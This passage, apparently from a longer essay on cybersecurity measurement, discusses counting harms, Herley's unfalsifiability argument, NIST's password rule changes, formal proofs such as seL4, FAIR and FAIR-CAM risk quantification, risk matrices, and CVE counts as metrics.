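Scott gives a real example of this. The US government stepped up operations against ransomware gangs, yet Microsoft's data appeared to show attacks nearly tripling in late 2024. The operations may have failed, or attacks might have quadrupled without them. ONCD's claim was too broad if it meant that no outcome data existed, but it was nearly true of measures that could show whether the strategy worked.

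### Counting harms instead of defenses

Scott proposes making harm the main measure of cybersecurity policy. By harm he means everything bad that incidents cause, including stolen money, interrupted services and physical injury. He distinguishes harms from attributes of the digital world, such as how many firms use a control or how many software vulnerabilities researchers find. An attribute matters to policymakers only if it affects harm, and usually nobody has tested whether it does. He criticizes GAO for suggesting a count of incident reports, which he regards as another attribute.

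He uses passwords as an example. NIST used to recommend complicated passwords and frequent changes. Many people responded by reusing similar passwords or adding "123!" to the end, and attackers learned to guess these patterns. A survey of how many organizations followed the advice could have shown steady progress while accounts became easier to break into.

It is less clear that counting harms would have exposed the mistake. The National Academies give the same account and credit the change in NIST's advice to empirical studies that looked directly at passwords and showed that longer passphrases could be both memorable and secure. A national total of cybercrime losses would have combined the effect of password rules with everything else that changed over the same years.

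Some of the earlier work suggests a more basic reason for the lack of progress: researchers were trying to measure something ill-defined. Jansen noted that the same system, with equally sensitive data, could be secure enough for one organization but not for another, because their objectives and tolerance for risk differ. A metric for comparing the two organizations might therefore mean little to either. The National Academies also treat security as an attribute of a system in a particular setting. Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, goes further and argues that no observation can show that a system is secure.

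Counting harms partly avoids this problem. A bank and a hospital may disagree about what it means to be secure, but money stolen from either can be measured in dollars. Other harms are harder to put on a common scale. Scott includes the theft of national security information and the loss of competitive advantage, and someone would have to decide how much these are worth. Victims may not notice a theft, and the indirect costs are hard to trace. Published totals can also be enormous. Scott quotes a former White House official who put the worldwide cost of cybercrime at $8.4 trillion in 2022 and predicted more than $23 trillion for 2027.

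Scott doesn't expect perfect figures, and he notes that economic and health statistics took decades to develop. He recommends building on two existing reporting requirements. The Securities and Exchange Commission requires companies to disclose incidents that matter to investors. CIRCIA, a 2022 law, calls for critical infrastructure operators to report incidents, although its reporting rules were not yet in force when he wrote in May 2025. He wants both to include consistent estimates of harm that victims update as they learn more, and a single federal office to analyze and publish the results.

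This would give the government a much better idea of how large the losses are and whether they are growing. Incident reports alone would not be enough to measure the effect of a control, because they come only from victims. Suppose 80% of the organizations that report a ransomware loss use MFA. If 95% of all similar organizations use it, those without it become victims almost five times as often as those with it. If only 60% use it, those with MFA become victims more than twice as often as those without it. To find out which is true, the government would have to survey organizations that had no incident, and it would still have to account for other differences between organizations with and without MFA.

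## The argument that security claims cannot be falsified

Cormac Herley, a Microsoft researcher, thinks part of the difficulty of measuring security is logical, whereas most of the people who called security metrics a hard problem expected research to solve it eventually. He argues that no observation can show that a system is secure. In *Unfalsifiability of security claims* (2016), he concluded that no possible evidence could contradict advice of the form "you must do X to be secure", so if the advice is wrong, nobody will find out.

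A claim is falsifiable if some possible observation would show it to be false. The philosopher Karl Popper thought this separated scientific theories from other kinds. Herley's concern is the practical one that people can't correct mistakes they can't detect, and it doesn't depend on Popper being right about science.

### Sufficient and necessary measures

Suppose a system is "secure" if it will avoid bad outcomes, such as thefts and takeovers, from now on. A successful attack shows that a system isn't secure, but no observation can show that it is. A system that has gone ten years without a break-in may still be broken into tomorrow.

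A measure is sufficient if every system that uses it is secure. For example, someone might claim that random passwords of more than 40 characters are safe from guessing. If an attacker guesses one, the claim is false.

A measure is necessary for security if every secure system uses it. For example, someone might claim that a secure password must have at least eight characters, including letters, digits and symbols. To refute this, a critic would have to produce a secure password that breaks the rule. Herley had used a six-character lowercase password at a major online retailer for fifteen years without incident, but that doesn't refute the rule, because an attacker might guess it next year.

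People can therefore easily go from claiming that a security measure is sufficient to claiming that it is necessary. Evidence that long random passwords resist guessing supports the claim that they are sufficient. The claim that everybody needs one is different, and no evidence can contradict it.

Softer wording doesn't make these claims much easier to falsify. "Without X, you could be attacked" is true of any attack that X doesn't make impossible, however unlikely. Calling X a "best practice" avoids making a claim.

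"X improves security" sounds more modest, and evidence can support it if people who use X suffer fewer takeovers than people who don't. But if both groups do equally well, X may still improve security. It may protect against something that hasn't happened yet, just as lifeboats make no difference to passengers until a ship sinks. Attackers may have found an easier route for now and may return to the one that X blocks. The attack may also be too rare for a difference to show up. Suppose it hits one user in a million each year and X halves that rate. In a year, two groups of 10 million users would have about 10 victims without X and 5 with it, but chance alone would divide 15 victims at least that unevenly about 30% of the time.

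These are all good reasons not to give up on X. But if its supporters can always fall back on one of them, no result will ever count against it.

### Lists that only grow

Herley draws two consequences from this. The first is that requirements accumulate. If an organization requires ten measures and an attacker gets past all of them, the list was clearly insufficient, so the organization adds an eleventh. To justify removing one of the original ten, it would have to show that an organization can be secure without that measure. No observation can show that, so any useless measure that gets onto the list stays there.

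The other consequence is that the measures can't be ranked systematically. If people knew how much each one reduced takeovers, they could put the largest reductions first. Instead, each measure rests on its own assumption about attackers. For a rule against writing passwords down, the assumption is that someone will look for the piece of paper, and for a rule about changing them regularly, it is that someone may be using an old one. People can only judge which assumption seems more plausible, and experts disagree. Herley cites a survey of 231 security experts who differed greatly on how important common advice is for ordinary users.

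Even small security questions can be hard to settle. In *The Unfalsifiability of Security Claims*, a lecture on the same argument, Herley recalls a 2009 dispute over whether websites should hide passwords behind dots as users type them. The security writer Bruce Schneier agreed with a proposal to stop hiding passwords, then conceded a week later that he had probably been wrong.

The lecture also has an example of requirements that seem reasonable separately but are impossible together. Users should choose strong random passwords, and they should never use the same one for two accounts. Suppose someone has 100 accounts and each password has 40 bits, meaning that it is chosen at random from 2^40, or about 1.1 trillion, possibilities. The passwords alone take 100 × 40 = 4,000 bits to remember. Herley then adds the effort of remembering which password goes with which account. The first account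 could go with any of 100 passwords, the second with any of the remaining 99, and so on, which gives 100! possible matchings. The total is

100 × 40 + log₂(100!) ≈ 4,000 + 524 = 4,524 bits

This is like memorizing the first 1,361 places of π. The extra 524 bits are arguably a mistake, because someone who learned the passwords in alphabetical order of account would already know which password belonged to which account. But the remaining 4,000 bits are still equivalent to about 1,200 digits of π, so the advice is impractical even with this correction.

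Using a different password for every account is sufficient to stop a thief who steals one password from using it elsewhere. If it is also necessary for all 100 accounts, then security requires something almost nobody can do. This assumes that people memorize their passwords. They could instead store them in a password manager or write them on a sheet of paper, but the usual advice was also never to write passwords down.

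### How NIST dropped its password rules

Requirements do sometimes disappear, and password rules are an example. In *Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit* (2017), Herley and van Oorschot traced the advice to mix letters, digits and symbols to Robert Morris and Ken Thompson in 1978. Morris and Thompson had seen users choose English words, and they assumed the rule would push people toward random-looking strings. They also recommended storing passwords only in scrambled form, which was good advice but made it hard to check whether the first rule worked.

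NIST later endorsed the approach with a formula for password strength. It gave a user-chosen password 4 bits for its first character and 2 bits for each of the next seven, according to Route Fifty's *How strong is your password?* (2005). An eight-character password therefore scored 18 bits on length alone, whether it was "password" or something obscure.

Researchers eventually tested these assumptions on real passwords. Herley and van Oorschot cite a study in which this kind of score poorly predicted how well passwords resisted guessing. In another, researchers could easily guess many users' new passwords from their old ones after a forced change.

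NIST replaced its password advice in June 2017 with *Special Publication 800-63B*. According to Schneier's *Changes in Password Best Practices*, the main changes were to drop complexity rules, drop regular expiration and let people use password managers. Samuels (2017) reported that Bill Burr, who wrote the original advice, told *The Wall Street Journal* that it might have done more harm than good.

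The latest revision, NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), is stricter. Services that follow it must not require a mixture of character types, and must not make users change a password unless there is evidence that someone has compromised it. They must:

- require at least 15 characters if the password is the only proof of identity, or at least eight if there is a second one;
- reject passwords that appear on a list of common or stolen ones;
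- allow password managers.

NIST also recommends letting users see their password as they type, so it partly agrees with the position that Schneier abandoned in 2009.

NIST's *Strength of Passwords*, an appendix to the guidelines, explains that the old rules did less than people expected because users met them in predictable ways, such as turning "password" into "Password1!".

This history seems to contradict Herley's statement about security measures that "no possible observation argues one out". The statement is too strong as a description of how organizations behave, since NIST dropped its rules because of observations. But the researchers had refuted only the narrower claim that the rules made passwords hard to guess. They didn't find a secure password without symbols, and a supporter could still insist that symbols are necessary against some attacker nobody has met yet. The evidence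 mattered because the rules came with a reason that people could test, though the change still took almost forty years.

The 15-character minimum could face the same difficulty. NIST justifies it on the grounds that longer passwords are harder to guess, and acknowledges that phishing and programs that record keystrokes work just as well on long passwords. Its appendix doesn't compare how often accounts with different minimum lengths are taken over.

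### Claims with a deadline

Herley's argument depends on "secure" having no time limit. A claim that a security measure is necessary becomes testable once it has a deadline, and such claims often turn out to be false. For example, one could claim that every account without MFA will be taken over within five months. Microsoft's takeover rates imply that about 99% of its accounts without MFA were not taken over in that time.

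Most people who call MFA necessary probably mean only that it makes a takeover much less likely. That is a better claim because data can support or contradict it. Data can also test the claim that a measure halves account takeovers in a particular population over a year. If takeovers are equally common in comparable groups with and without the measure, the claim is wrong. Herley explicitly exempts claims of this kind from his argument, so it gives no reason to dismiss quantified estimates of risk reduction.

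Herley asks people to state in advance when a measure should make a visible difference. For lifeboats, the condition is that the ship sinks. If ships with and without lifeboats lost the same share of their passengers when they sank, there would be no case for lifeboats. The condition also has to be precise. "Given a sufficiently motivated attacker" is too vague, because a supporter can explain any disappointing result by saying that the attackers weren't motivated enough. In the IEEE interview *Cormac Herley Rethinks How We Measure Cybercrime’s Impact and Cybersecurity’s Effectiveness* (2017), he gives managers a simple version of this test, which is to describe the evidence that would convince them that their policy is wrong.

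A claim can be falsifiable in principle and still be untested. In 2017 Herley and van Oorschot knew of no trials or observations showing better outcomes for people who followed password rules, heeded browsers' certificate warnings or stayed alert for suspicious links.

Even a well-tested claim becomes outdated. *Security Science (SecSci), Basic Concepts and Mathematical Foundations* (2025) says that "all security claims have a lifetime" because later attacks may fall outside the model a claim is based on, and it calls this the field's best-kept secret.

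In *The Unfalsifiability of Security Claims*, a blog post about the paper, Schneier (2016) called the argument "both true and not true". He agreed that it is easier to demand that every airline passenger remove their shoes than to show that they needn't. But he thought people could still compare measures by cost-effectiveness, even if doing so was often "more of an art than a science". Herley replied in the comments that he agreed and wanted to see far more such comparisons. His complaint was about people who invoked a sufficiently motivated attacker whenever a measure showed no benefit.

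The two men disagree less than Schneier's verdict suggests. Schneier is right that a limited budget forces people to drop some measures, even if claims that those measures are necessary can't be falsified. But comparing cost-effectiveness requires an estimate of how much risk each measure removes, and FIPS 65 showed how easily people can substitute a guess for that estimate.

### Proofs about a specification

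Another possible way to answer the argument is to define security as meeting a formal specification, a precise list of what a system must or must not do. People can check whether a system meets the specification, sometimes by mathematical proof, and can show that a measure is unnecessary by finding a system that meets the specification without it.

But the result is then no longer directly about harm. Herley and van Oorschot consider the claim that a 128-bit encryption key is more secure than a 64-bit one. If "more secure" means "longer", the claim is true by definition and predicts nothing. The claim predicts fewer break-ins only if attackers try to guess keys and can guess a 64-bit key but not a 128-bit one; a key's length gives no protection if the key is stolen.

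*Guarantees in Security* (Böhme, 2024) describes how the developers of the operating system kernel seL4 proved that it kept information confidential according to a stated policy. The proof took 200,000 lines, or roughly 23 for each of the kernel's approximately 8,700 lines of code. Four years later, researchers revealed an attack called Spectre. Processors save time by running some instructions before it is certain they will be needed, and Spectre uses the resulting small differences in timing to work out secret data. It violated seL4's confidentiality even though nobody had found an error in the proof, because the specification didn't cover timing.

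Adding "timing must not depend on secrets" to the specification requires translating it into rules that a computer can check. One rule might deal with Spectre and another with Meltdown, a related attack, and future processors may have other shortcuts that leak information in new ways. Marcel Böhme thinks the seL4 project would have to formalize all of these to recover its original guarantee.

Proofs also need assumptions about attackers, and Herley points out that some of these are much easier to correct than others. If a proof wrongly assumes that attackers can't solve a certain mathematical problem, the mistake is exposed when one of them solves it. But no observation will ever disprove an assumption that attackers can get a file of scrambled passwords, and assumptions of this second kind, about what attackers can do, are the ones that make extra defenses look necessary.

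Proofs are still useful, because engineers often need a method that is good enough and don't care whether it is the only one. Herley and van Oorschot think a proof is valuable mainly because it concentrates doubt on its assumptions, which gives people fewer things to worry about. An unnecessary proof may also do less damage than an unnecessary rule. In his replies on Schneier's blog, Herley contrasted verifying a program once with making two billion users carry out some action.

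### Whether security can be a science

By 2017, several governments were promoting and funding research under the name "Science of Security". Herley and van Oorschot reviewed this research alongside older work on the philosophy of science, and did not find that it followed scientific principles any better than other security research. They criticized researchers for treating mathematical guarantees as facts about real systems, leaving their assumptions unstated, and looking for evidence that confirmed what they already believed. Researchers also often demonstrated a new attack without explaining which belief it disproved, but another attack adds little if everybody already thinks the system is insecure.

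Some researchers reply that security is a special case because it has intelligent opponents, no permanent laws and technology that changes every month. Herley and van Oorschot reject this as an excuse. Biologists study pathogens that evolve, astronomers can't run experiments on stars, and most sciences have few laws of the kind found in physics. I think these examples show that a field can test its claims under difficult conditions, but they don't show that security results will last as long as results in those sciences.

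Bacteria may take years to evolve resistance to a drug, but a criminal can read a study of a security control and change methods the same week.

Herley and van Oorschot also admit that falsifiability is an imperfect test. Popper once called Darwinism untestable and later retracted the claim. They don't want all of security to become a science, since much of it is engineering. Their most useful demand is a modest one, that people who recommend a defense should point to better outcomes among those who use it.

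Marcel Böhme accepts that nobody can prove a real system invulnerable and that some attacks will always get through, but he thinks counterexamples can bring proofs and other defenses steadily closer to reality. In what he calls vulnerability-guided hardening, researchers look for a way to break a system despite its defense, fix both the system and the method that failed to protect it, and then look for the next break. After Spectre, for example, they would repair the kernel and also extend the method of proof to cover timing.

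This is a sensible way to improve defenses, but it only tests whether they are sufficient. Each counterexample is a reason to add something, and no step checks whether any existing defense is unnecessary. The process also doesn't measure risk reduction. A team that has fixed 50 flaws knows those 50 are gone, but not how many remain or how often attackers would have used the ones it fixed.

Recent work has mostly restated or extended Herley's argument. *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* (2026) states the asymmetry in formal logic: one bad run refutes the claim that a program is safe, but testing can't establish it. In *Uncertainty in security* (2025), Martijn Dekker, a University of Amsterdam professor who has also been head of information security at the bank ABN AMRO, applies the argument to removing controls. He notes that when someone proposes dropping a control, nobody can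 refute the objection that the organization would become less secure. European rules that make executives personally liable for security failures give them another reason to keep every control. He expects unnecessary controls to accumulate until they make systems fragile, a process he calls "cyber senescence".

Dekker points out that security products caused two large outages. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million computers, and in 2025 a faulty update to Cloudflare's bot-management system disrupted services that relied on the company. These incidents show that controls can cause losses, which belong in any estimate of their net effect. They are weak evidence that unnecessary controls accumulate, though, because in each case one widely used product failed, and Dekker doesn't show that it was unnecessary.

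His diagnosis also runs into Herley's problem. If nobody can show that a control is unnecessary, nobody can show that it is waste, and Dekker lists how to identify waste as a research question. For common incidents, a company could test a claim that has a deadline by dropping the control in half of its offices, chosen at random, and comparing losses after a year. An executive who is personally liable for the result may be unwilling to run such a test.

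## FAIR, which compares attacker capability with control strength

A company that can't run a trial of security controls can use Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR) to estimate what each control would save before deciding which ones to buy. The method breaks one hard estimate into several smaller ones. Jack Jones published it in 2006, according to *Module 1*. The Open Group, an industry consortium, has since made it a two-part standard. Its *Standard for Risk Taxonomy (O-RT)* contains the definitions, and its *Standard for Risk Analysis (O-RA)* contains the procedure.

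### Splitting risk into parts

The Open Group defines risk as the probable frequency and probable magnitude of future loss. FAIR therefore starts with loss event frequency, which is how often losses happen, and loss magnitude, which is how much each one costs. Multiplying their averages gives an expected loss per year, the same quantity as ALE. FAIR then splits the frequency:

loss event frequency = threat event frequency × vulnerability

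A threat event is an attack or accident that could cause a loss. A technician tripping over a power cord is a threat event, but it is not a loss event if the plug stays in and nobody is hurt. FAIR uses "vulnerability" to mean the probability that a threat event leads to a loss, whereas in security the word usually means a flaw in software.

An analyst with good records can estimate vulnerability by counting. If 4 out of 100 attempts succeed, it is 4%. Google's study of login challenges was a count of this kind. Without such records, the analyst has to compare two other estimates. Threat capability is the attacker's level of skill and resources, and resistance strength is the highest level of capability that a control can withstand. FAIR puts both on a percentile scale from 0 to 100, and an attempt succeeds if the attacker's capability is higher than the control's resistance:

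vulnerability = Pr(threat capability > resistance strength)

Threat event frequency also has two parts: how often attackers come into contact with the system and how likely they are to act when they do. FAIR divides loss magnitude into primary losses, such as the cost of repairs, and secondary losses, which arise when customers, regulators or others react to the incident. In an invented example, an incident costs $50,000 to clean up and has a 10% chance of leading to a $500,000 lawsuit, so the average loss magnitude is $100,000.

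FAIR's main advantage over ALE is that analysts have to specify which of these quantities a control changes. A firewall reduces contact with attackers. A visible camera at a cash machine makes a thief less likely to act. Authentication raises resistance strength, and backups reduce the cost of an incident.

### Six attempts a year

In an invented example, an analyst expects six attempts a year on a customer database. She thinks the attackers' capability is between 40 and 80 and the database's resistance is between 60 and 90, with every value in each range equally likely. An attempt can succeed only if the capability is above 60, which happens half the time. In those cases, the resistance is lower than the capability a third of the time. The vulnerability is therefore 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6, and the six attempts should cause one loss event a year.

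The analyst then considers a control that would raise the resistance to between 70 and 95. By the same reasoning, vulnerability falls to 1/4 × 1/5 = 5%, and six attempts a year should cause 0.3 loss events. If each loss event costs $100,000, the control saves $70,000 a year.

But if the attackers are 10 points stronger than she thought, between 50 and 90, vulnerability with the control is 20%. There are then 1.2 loss events a year, more than she originally expected without the control.

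| Attackers' capability | Resistance strength | Vulnerability | Loss events per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40–80 | 60–90 (without the control) | 16.7% | 1 |
| 40–80 | 70–95 (with the control) | 5% | 0.3 |
| 50–90 | 60–90 (without the control) | 37.5% | 2.25 |
| 50–90 | 70–95 (with the control) | 20% | 1.2 |

The mistake is harmless if the company is only deciding whether to buy the control, because the control prevents more loss events against the stronger attackers, 1.05 a year instead of 0.7. But the remaining risk is four times what the analyst reported, which is a serious error if the company is deciding whether the database is now safe enough to hold medical records.

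Stronger attackers don't always make a control more valuable. If the attackers' capability were between 90 and 100, all six attempts would succeed without the control and 5.7 with it. The control would then prevent only 0.3 loss events a year.

### Simulating thousands of years

Analysts who use FAIR usually run a Monte Carlo simulation. A computer picks a random capability and a random resistance from the analyst's ranges, records a loss if the capability is higher, and repeats this thousands of times. It also picks the number of attempts and the cost of each loss at random. This produces a distribution of annual losses, so the analyst can report, for instance, that losses should exceed $1 million in one year out of ten. The distribution largely resolves Soo Hoo's complaint that ALE gives the same figure for frequent small losses and rare disasters.

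The result depends on the shape of each distribution as well as its range. The Open Group asks analysts for a minimum, a maximum and a most likely value, but lets them choose the distribution. Suppose the analyst in the example keeps her original ranges but decides that values near the middle are more likely, and so uses triangular distributions that peak at the midpoints instead of flat ones. The vulnerability without the control then falls from 16.7% to about 7.3%, which more than halves the predicted number of losses even though no control has been added.

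The Open Group also assumes that the risk factors are independent, which can understate the chance of a very bad year. Suppose the vulnerability is 20% and attackers make six attempts in a year. If each attempt separately has a 20% chance of success, the chance that all six succeed is about 1 in 16,000. If instead there is a 20% chance that criminals have found a way around the control, so that either every attempt succeeds or none does, the chance of six losses is 1 in 5. The average is 1.2 losses a year in both cases. The analyst's range for attacker capability may reflect differences between attackers, her uncertainty about all of them, or both. A simulation that draws a new capability value for each attempt treats the whole range as differences between attackers.

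### Betting on an estimate

The ranges usually come from experts. The Open Group wants the true value to fall inside an expert's range 90% of the time, below it 5% of the time and above it 5% of the time. An expert whose ranges meet this standard is called "calibrated". The Open Group credits many of its ideas about calibration to Douglas Hubbard, who wrote *How to Measure Anything*.

An expert begins with an absurdly wide range, which might be 10 to 300 feet for the wingspan of a Boeing 787, and narrows it. The expert then imagines choosing between two bets that could each win $1,000. One pays if the true wingspan is inside the range, and the other is a spin of a wheel that pays out 90% of the time. An expert who prefers the wheel is less than 90% sure of the range and should widen it. The range is right when the expert has no preference between the two bets.

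Experts can also split a hard question into easier ones. Someone who has no idea how many plays Shakespeare wrote might guess that he worked for 10 to 30 years and wrote one to three plays a year, which gives 10 to 90 plays.

These exercises work because people can look up the answers and find out whether they were overconfident. A company can check some security estimates the same way. If an expert estimates how many laptops it will lose next year, the IT department can count the losses. But nobody can look up an attacker's capability percentile afterward, so the $1,000 bet could never be settled. An expert who estimates wingspans and laptop losses very well might still be badly wrong about attackers.

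### Percentiles of an undefined population

The Open Group acknowledges part of this problem. Like the National Academies, it compares security controls to a rope, and it concedes that controls have no scale of force as well defined as the one for ropes.

A percentile also needs a population, and the standard is inconsistent about which one to use. Its summary of the factors defines threat capability as an attacker's rank within a "threat community", a group with shared characteristics, such as cybercriminals or disgruntled employees. But its password example uses attackers in general as the population. An eight-character password with mixed characters might resist 80% of all attackers, while the threat community being assessed might rank around the 90th percentile.

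If the population is the threat community itself, its members fill the scale from 0 to 100 by definition. A control at the 80th percentile stops 80% of them, and if they all attack equally often, vulnerability is 20%. The comparison adds no information, because the analyst must already know what share of attackers the control stops to place it on the scale. If the population is all attackers, nobody has a list of them from which to build the scale.

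A control's rating can also change while the control stays the same. Suppose there are 1,000 attackers and a control stops the 800 weakest, which puts it at the 80th percentile. If 1,000 beginners then download an attack tool and the control stops all of them, it rises to the 90th percentile because it now stops 1,800 of 2,000 attackers, even though the same 200 can still get past it.

The Open Group tells analysts to estimate the frequency of losses directly, instead of using these percentiles, if they have good records, and warns that the lower levels of the tree are more abstract. But it suggests comparing capability and resistance for choosing between controls, because a company can't tell from its past losses what a control it has never used would do. FAIR is therefore weakest at estimating how much risk a control removes.

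A control can also change who attacks. FAIR allows for this, since attackers may be less likely to act if a target looks difficult, but an analyst can easily count the benefit twice. Suppose the new control in the invented example discourages every attacker with a capability below 60, so attempts fall from six a year to three. An analyst who keeps the vulnerability at 5% would predict 0.15 losses a year. But the attackers who gave up would have failed anyway. The stronger ones who remain have a 10% chance of success, so there are still 0.3 losses a year.

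The comparison can still be useful. When two analysts disagree about an estimate, The Open Group recommends running the analysis both ways to see whether the difference matters. In the invented example, the control saves $70,000 a year against the weaker attackers and $105,000 against the stronger ones. The company should buy it at $30,000 a year in either case, but at $90,000 the decision depends on the attackers' capability, which the company has no way to measure.

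The Open Group also has two labels for low risk estimates that might mislead people. A risk is "fragile" if it is low only because a single control is working, and "unstable" if it is low only because few people have tried to cause harm. Its example of an unstable risk is a rogue database administrator, which most companies rarely face but often have little to stop. These labels are useful because a company with strong controls can have the same expected loss as one with weak controls that is rarely attacked.

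### Controls that look after other controls

Jones introduced an extension of FAIR in 2021, according to the FAIR Institute's *At FAIRCON21, Jack Jones Introduces the FAIR Controls Analytics Model (FAIR-CAM™)*. FAIR, which the institute maintains and promotes, was already well over a decade old by then. The institute's *An Overview of FAIR-CAM* opens with the question of how much risk reduction an organization got from its most recent major investment, and acknowledges that defensible answers have "evaded the risk management profession".

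FAIR-CAM sorts controls by what they do:

- Loss event controls directly affect how often losses happen or how much they cost. Examples are passwords, antivirus software and backups.
- Variance management controls keep other controls working. An audit that finds a misconfigured firewall is one example.
- Decision support controls help people make better choices. They include training, security policies and risk analysis itself.

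FAIR-CAM also describes how these functions depend on each other. A company can prevent a loss by keeping the attacker away, deterring the attacker or resisting the attack, any one of which is enough. But it detects an intrusion only if something records the evidence, someone reviews it in time, and the reviewer recognizes what it means. Suppose logs capture 80% of intrusions and staff recognize half of those. The company then detects 40% of intrusions, and better logs would raise this to at most 50%.

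The FAIR Institute's *FAIR Controls Analytics Model (FAIR-CAM)* (2025), the current standard, divides a control's effectiveness into capability, coverage and reliability. Capability here means how well the control does its job when it works as designed, not the attacker's capability. Coverage is how much of the organization the control protects, and reliability is how consistently it works.

Suppose a login control protects 80% of accounts, works 90% of the time and, when working, stops 95% of attacks on the accounts it protects. If attacks are spread evenly across accounts and over time, it stops 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.95, or about 68%, of them. This figure doesn't apply if attackers look for unprotected accounts.

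For reliability, FAIR Institute gives a formula that uses the number of times a year that a control fails, *F*, and the number of days each failure lasts, *D*:

reliability = (1 − *F*/365)^*D*

Suppose a control fails *F* times a year and each failure lasts *D* days. The chance that a failure begins on any given day is *F*/365, and the control is working today if no failure began in the last *D* days. A control that fails once a year for 36 days is about 91% reliable. Fixing the failure within 7 days raises its reliability to about 98%.

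The FAIR Institute applies the formula to a web application firewall, which blocks certain kinds of attack on a website. A company without the firewall has a 10% chance each year of a break-in that would cost $10 million. The firewall fails twice a year and the company checks it every 90 days, so an average failure lasts 45 days and the reliability is about 78%. The firewall lowers the yearly chance of a break-in to about 2%, which makes it worth about $800,000 a year. The FAIR Institute stresses that these numbers are only illustrations.

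The example shows the value of routine checks. If the company checked the firewall every week, an average failure would last 3.5 days and the chance of a break-in would fall to about 0.2%. The extra checks would save about $200,000 a year. A list of controls that recorded only whether the company had a firewall would not show that saving.

But the example also assumes that the firewall stops every attack while it works, although the FAIR Institute acknowledges that such firewalls are less effective against sophisticated attackers. And it multiplies the chance of a break-in over a year by the chance that the firewall is down on a particular day. That would be reasonable if an attacker made a single attempt at a random time. An attacker who tries every week while the website has a flaw needs only one attempt to coincide with a failure, which could easily happen with two failures of 45 days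 each. The firewall might then remove much less than 80% of the risk.

The FAIR Institute calls this approach "inherently more reliable" than the way "classic" FAIR derives vulnerability. That is probably right, because a company can count the days a firewall was down but can't measure a percentile. The Institute accepts that companies will often lack data and have to start with calibrated guesses or industry benchmarks.

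Software can also replace these quantities with proxies. According to SAFE's *FAIR-CAM Controls*, the documentation for a commercial product, the software scores security findings, such as misconfigurations, and converts the total into a reliability value. The score may be useful, but it doesn't measure the share of the year that the control was working, and using it in place of that share would require evidence that the two agree.

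### The case against color-coded matrices

Defenders of FAIR argue that the usual alternative is worse. Many organizations rate the likelihood and impact of each risk on a scale such as 1 to 5, then multiply the ratings or look up a color in a grid called a risk matrix. The Open Group objects that these ratings mean different things to different people, that they can't express a range that crosses the boundary between two ratings, and that a 5 is probably not five times as bad as a 1.

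These problems can make a risk matrix rank the smaller of two risks higher. Suppose a likelihood of 1–20% scores 1, a likelihood of 21–40% scores 2, and any loss between $1 million and $10 million scores 4. A 20% chance of losing $9 million scores 1 × 4 = 4. A 21% chance of losing $1 million scores 2 × 4 = 8. The matrix ranks the second risk higher, but its expected loss is $210,000, compared with $1.8 million for the first.

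Jones made a related argument after Michael Chertoff, a former US Secretary of Homeland Security, warned in *Harvard Business Review* that financial models of cyber risk could give an "overly rosy" picture, depending on their data. In RiskLens' *Cyber Risk Quantification Too “Rosy”?*, Jones replied that even the most superficial qualitative ratings depend on data, because people must have some reason to choose "high" over "medium". He added that quantification at least lets analysts show how uncertain they are. Jones co-founded RiskLens, which sells FAIR software.

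I think Jones is right that bad data is no reason to prefer a matrix. Someone can check an estimate of "between one and 20 losses a year", while "medium" could mean anything. The numbers are also easier to dispute because The Open Group requires analysts to record their assumptions and the source of every estimate.

But this doesn't show that FAIR's estimates are accurate, or even that people who use them make better decisions. *Module 1* quotes a warning from ISO/IEC 27005, an international standard on security risk, that quantitative analysis without auditable data can create "an illusion of worth and accuracy". RiskLens advertises that it simulates 50,000 years of losses. This makes the arithmetic very precise, but if the analyst has underestimated the attackers' capability by 10 points, every simulated year includes that error.

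### Scoring the forecasts

The obvious way to settle the argument is to compare forecasts with what happened, but researchers seldom do this. Erola, Agrafiotis and colleagues (2022) write in *A system to calculate Cyber Value-at-Risk* that methods of assessing cyber risk are rarely validated against real cases, and that there is generally no rigorous framework for measuring the benefits of the controls that experts consider necessary.

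Erola and colleagues built their own simulation of assets, threats, controls and harms, and applied it to an organization that had suffered a serious incident. They report that its predictions were representative of the actual financial loss. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because it is a single case, the incident had already happened, and the model was not FAIR. Because the organization was picked for having had a serious incident, we also can't tell from this case whether the model exaggerates the risk to organizations that had none.

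FAIR-CAM has had even less time to build up a record. *Control Physiology* (2026) says it has "so far remained theoretical" and presents a simulation of it that includes 1,000 runs of a ransomware attack on a hospital. A simulation can show what FAIR-CAM's assumptions imply, such as how failures spread when the monitoring is itself broken, but not whether real hospitals behave that way.

The Open Group calls an estimate accurate if the outcome falls inside its range, so a single result is weak evidence of an analyst's skill. Suppose an analyst claims 90% confidence, but her ranges contain the truth only 70% of the time. She has about a 15% chance of getting at least nine of ten independent forecasts right, and about a 4% chance of getting at least 18 of 20 right. A company could collect 20 forecasts within a year or two by asking for ranges on things it can count, such as phishing reports,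 lost laptops and days when a control was down.

Counting loss events is harder because The Open Group classifies a breach as only a threat event until somebody detects it. Better monitoring alone can therefore raise the count and make a forecast look too low. A good record on common events is also weak evidence that the same analysts can predict rare disasters, for which the company may never collect 20 outcomes.

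## Vulnerability counts and severity scores as measures of software security

Organizations that can't count their losses often count the vulnerabilities in their software, which are flaws that an attacker could use. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) program gives each reported vulnerability an identifier, such as CVE-2017-0144, and a short structured record, so that vendors, researchers and IT departments know they are discussing the same flaw. Analysts at NIST's National Vulnerability Database (NVD) then add details such as a severity score and the affected products, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of NIST’s Management of the National Vulnerability Database* (2026).

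The number of CVE records a product gets in a year depends on how hard people search for flaws as well as on how many it has, so a product with fewer records is not necessarily safer. If researchers find 2% of the 1,000 flaws in one program and half of the 100 flaws in another, the first gets 20 records and the second gets 50.

This happened to OpenSSL, the encryption software behind many websites. In 2014 researchers revealed a flaw called Heartbleed, which let anyone on the internet read parts of a server's memory, including passwords and secret keys. Many more people then began working on the code. By the end of 2016 they had found and fixed 91 vulnerabilities and made the code much simpler, according to *The Impact of a Major Security Event on an Open Source Project* (2020). The paper concludes that a low count may only mean that nobody on a project is looking for vulnerabilities. In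 *Software Security Economics* (2012), Neuhaus and Plattner found a similar pattern in the browser maker Mozilla's code and in the web server Tomcat, where the number of fixes rose and fell with the number of people making them. The counts can't show whether more flaws were found because more people were working on the code, or whether more people were needed because there were more flaws to fix. Scott would count harms instead of vulnerabilities.

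### Does finding flaws use them up?

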